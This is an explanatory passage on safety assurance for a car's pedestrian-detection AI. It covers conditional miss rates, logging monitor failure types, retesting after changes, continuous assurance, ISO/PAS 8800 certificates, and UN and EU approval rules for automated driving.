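An emergency brake matters only when the driver has failed to react, so a detector's miss rate averaged over all encounters is a poor guide to how often the brake will fail when needed. Suppose the fleet meets a million pedestrians a week, and in ten of these encounters the driver does not brake in time. If the detector misses 1% of those ten pedestrians, the brake will fail when needed about once in ten weeks. But the people drivers overlook are probably hard to see, so the detector may miss 20% of them, which would be two failures a week.

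The same calculation has to include needless braking. If the fleet drives 100,000 hours a week and brakes needlessly once every 10,000 hours, it makes ten needless emergency stops a week, the same as the number of encounters in which a driver needed help. A driver behind may be unable to stop in time. Track tests, unlike a table of detection scores, can show how quickly the car recovers from a false alarm and whether a following car can avoid a collision.

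The decision about night rain also belongs at this level. The detector still found almost 97% of pedestrians in those conditions, so switching the function off would remove a good deal of protection. Leaving it on while warning the driver not to rely on it might prevent more injuries, provided the function does not brake too often without cause. The developer has to compare the two kinds of harm for the whole vehicle before choosing.

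### What the log has to record

After release, recordings from the cars also become evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that either lets the car continue or intervenes. Such a monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. The paper shows that recording these failures without their type can make a system look much safer than it is.

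An invented example shows why the type of failure matters. A good monitor fails once in 10,000 decisions, but almost all its failures are misses, and it raises a false alarm only once in 10 million decisions. A bad monitor fails once in 1,000 decisions, and half its failures are false alarms. If the log contains one failure of unknown type, the bad monitor is 10 times as likely as the good one to have produced it, which is weak evidence against the monitor. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, the bad monitor is 5,000 times as likely to have produced it, which is very strong evidence.

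In the paper's scenario, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most once in about nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes roughly 900 billion decisions without a failure, followed by a single failure. With the coarse log, about 10 billion further decisions without a failure restore the required 95% confidence. If the log records the type of failure, the cautious calculation requires about 10 trillion. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day and make ten decisions a second would need three days to make 10 billion decisions and seven and a half years to make 10 trillion. If the assessor cannot rule out that one type of failure practically never occurs, no amount of driving restores the required confidence.

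These are worst cases over all the beliefs that the assessor's prior evidence allows, and they concern extremely low failure rates. Whether a failure is a miss or a false alarm makes no difference if there are no failures. If there are failures but their types are lost, the assessor can stay cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible mix of misses and false alarms and using the lowest result.

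The log should record each decision with its inputs, the software version, the driving conditions and a later verdict on whether the decision was right. This is hard to judge when the car intervened, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct that from the recording, and their verdict depends on their model of how the other road users would have behaved.

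### What to repeat after a change

How much of the five stages the developer has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | Data quality | Uncertainty analysis | Distribution checks | Drift validation | Parameter study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training data, no retraining yet | Check the new images and search for leakage | No repeat | Compare the larger dataset with the ODD | No repeat | No repeat |
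| Retraining | No repeat if the data is unchanged | Repeat | Rebuild the reference if it uses the network's own features | Repeat the miss-rate tests | Repeat for the most sensitive settings |
| Changed threshold | No repeat | Recount misses and false alarms | No repeat | Recount misses | Test the range around the new value |
| New camera | Repeat with the new images | Repeat | Build a new reference | Repeat | Repeat |
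| Wider ODD | Add the new conditions to the coverage table | Test the new conditions | Extend the reference | Inject changes in the new conditions | Widen the ranges |

Changing a threshold requires the least retesting. The developer can recalculate the results from saved test scores without rerunning the network, provided those tests did not guide the choice of the new threshold. However, a drift monitor that counts boxes per kilometre will register the new threshold as a change in road conditions.

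After retraining the detector, the developer has to test it with the radar monitor again, even if the detector's miss rate is unchanged. Suppose the old version missed four adults in dark coats, all of whom the monitor detected, and the new version misses four children between parked cars, whom the monitor also misses. The detector still has four misses in 1,000, but the earlier combined figure for detector and monitor is no longer valid.

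A new camera affects all five stages even if the network is unchanged, because every image now looks slightly different. Widening the ODD usually requires other changes too. To add night rain back to the ODD, the developer would have to improve the detector with new data and retraining, which would also invalidate the results for the other three conditions. The developer would also need to review the hazard analysis, since longer stopping distances or new kinds of road may create new hazards.

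*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* points to statistical methods that carry over some confidence from the earlier version of a system to the new one, but the developer must first justify the belief that the change was an improvement. This is easier to justify for a small threshold change than for a network trained from scratch.

### Automating the repeats

With monthly updates, a team could easily forget which results depended on which dataset. Continuous assurance records these connections in software. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI that takes this approach for AI systems in general. An organisation first translates its requirements into metrics and thresholds that a program can read. A scheduled date, a model update, drift or an unusual result then triggers a new assessment.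 The program collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's status. An outside auditor can have access to the same records.

For the pedestrian detector, the developer could link each piece of evidence to the exact versions of the data, model, threshold and camera it depends on. When an engineer registers a retrained model, the program marks the miss-rate claim as unsupported, starts the tests and blocks the release until they pass. The label audit keeps its status because the data has not changed.

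Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* offers a further step, in which software turns a formal version of the safety argument into monitors for the car. For example, if the argument assumes that the car recognises night rain, a monitor could compare the wiper setting and the clock with the status of pedestrian braking. The institute also offers to analyse whether pieces of evidence are independent. The page advertises a service and gives no results from a production car.

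Lee and colleagues consider constant change a main reason why a fixed safety case fails for AI. They are describing systems built on large language models that an outside supplier may alter without notice. The detector is easier to control because its weights stay frozen between releases. But its automated checks cover only the criteria someone has written down. If no criterion limits processing time, the program will approve a slow network every month.

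### What the certificates cover

What a certificate under ISO/PAS 8800 means depends heavily on what was certified, as two prominent examples show. Car buyers and suppliers who see such a certificate may assume that an independent body has found the AI safe.

In 2025, the testing company SGS announced that its German branch, SGS-TÜV Saar, had awarded the car maker Geely Auto the first certificate for an AI safety process under ISO/PAS 8800. After several assessments, the auditors found that the process met the specification. Like an Automotive SPICE rating, the certificate covers how the company works and does not measure how often its cars fail to detect pedestrians.

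The second certificate went to the chip design company Synopsys in 2026. According to SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026), it covers MACsec, a module that encrypts, decrypts and authenticates data on a car's internal network. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) presents it as certifying product behaviour and not just a process, which distinguishes it from Geely's. However, the product contains no learned model that recognises anything. It can help to ensure that camera data reaches the detector unaltered and on time, but it cannot correct a detector that overlooks children.

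SGS adds that the specification had until then mostly been used for complete AI systems or models, so assessors have examined more than the two certificates cover. Buyers of a certified component should ask for the documents behind the certificate. Synopsys supplies an AI safety analysis, an assurance argument and the assessment report with its module, so a reader can check which claim the assessor accepted and under which assumptions.

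### Vehicle approval in the EU and under UN rules

Unlike a certificate, which is voluntary, approval is legally required to sell a car in many countries. The rules depend on whether a human or the system is driving. An emergency brake that assists a human driver falls under UN Regulation 152. This regulation, from the UN commission UNECE, covers cars and light vans and mainly concerns urban driving. An annex deals with the safety of electronic control systems.

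The EU applies this regulation through its own type-approval law. A text from the Council of the EU updates the EU list to a newer series of amendments, with provisions for avoiding an impact or reducing its severity. According to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025), an EU update covering Regulation 152 and several others took effect on 1 September 2025. The vehicle is approved with regard to its braking system, so the developer cannot treat the approval as proof that the detector meets a 1% limit in each condition.

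Self-driving cars face stricter demands on the argument itself. On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* summarises. They apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within an ODD, including those that may ask a human to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they do not cover driver assistance. The same pedestrian detector would therefore come under these rules in a robotaxi but not in the emergency braking system of an ordinary car.

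The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must support this claim with evidence from simulation, track tests and real driving. After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. The rules are based on the assumption that the software does not learn in the vehicle, so every change must come as an update that the developer can test first.

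In the US, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) likewise lists a valid safety case, the testing environment and monitoring after deployment among the parts of the draft. At a UN session in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on such elements than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This gives the assurance argument legal weight, and authorities have the difficult job of judging whether its premises are sound.

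As of December 2026, the new UN regulation has been adopted but does not yet apply. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party expected it to enter into force in January 2027. It will bind countries that apply it under a 1958 UN agreement, including Japan and the EU members, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The parallel technical regulation is for countries such as the US, China and Canada, which must first write it into their own law.

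The EU's approval law for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, already provides for a safety management system, traffic scenarios, criteria for judging validation results (including simulation results) and reports from cars in use. At UN level, the details are still changing. A follow-up working group plans to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes safety-case provisions and end-to-end systems, in which learned software covers the whole path from sensor data to driving commands.

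### ISO/IEC 22440

Standards bodies are also working on ISO/IEC 22440, a series of technical specifications on functional safety and AI that reaches beyond cars and will be used together with each industry's safety standards. Part 1 contains the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional technology that safeguards an AI system, and AI that helps to develop or verify a safety function. The pedestrian detector could involve all three: the network itself, a hand-written plausibility check and an AI tool that labels the training images.

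The series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is still being drafted. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists Part 3, which contains application examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A developer preparing a release in December 2026 can use the drafts for orientation but has to base the safety argument on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

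The testing company TÜV SÜD also describes the series as under development, and says that few established procedures turn AI test results into evidence for approval. It has partnered with the software company QuantPi, whose tests give statistical confidence limits without access to the model's internals or training data. Such a test could independently confirm a miss rate, but the data quality stage would still be necessary because the test could not show that the test images came from the same drives as the training images.

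### The objection that stages become paperwork

An experienced engineer might object that all this will produce documents without making the car safer. Five stages, three conditions and twelve updates a year make 180 sets of results. A team under time pressure will copy last month's text, choose criteria that the model is sure to meet and give the folder to an assessor who only checks that no pages are missing. Process certificates could encourage this, because a company earns them by having the procedure.

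The objection is partly right, and the small argument for the detector contains an example. In the first release, the car brakes whenever a score exceeds 0.5 and does nothing else with the scores, so the limit on calibration error has no effect on the car's behaviour. Unless the developer plans to use the scores for gentle braking later, the team could drop that criterion and spend the time on a limit for processing delay.

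A useful stage changes decisions. In the invented project, the developer sent drivers out to record more children because of the coverage table, and removed night rain from the ODD because of the uncertainty analysis. Before the test for each stage, the developer can write down what would happen if the stage failed. If the release would go ahead anyway, the stage only produces paperwork. A stage that has never failed is harder to judge, because it may be useless or the team may have worked well.

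The developer can distinguish these cases by planting a fault. Someone outside the team removes 5% of the boxes from a copy of the dataset and submits it as a new version. Experts who search images containing 300 pedestrians should find about 15 without a box. If their report lists no defects, they did not look at the images.
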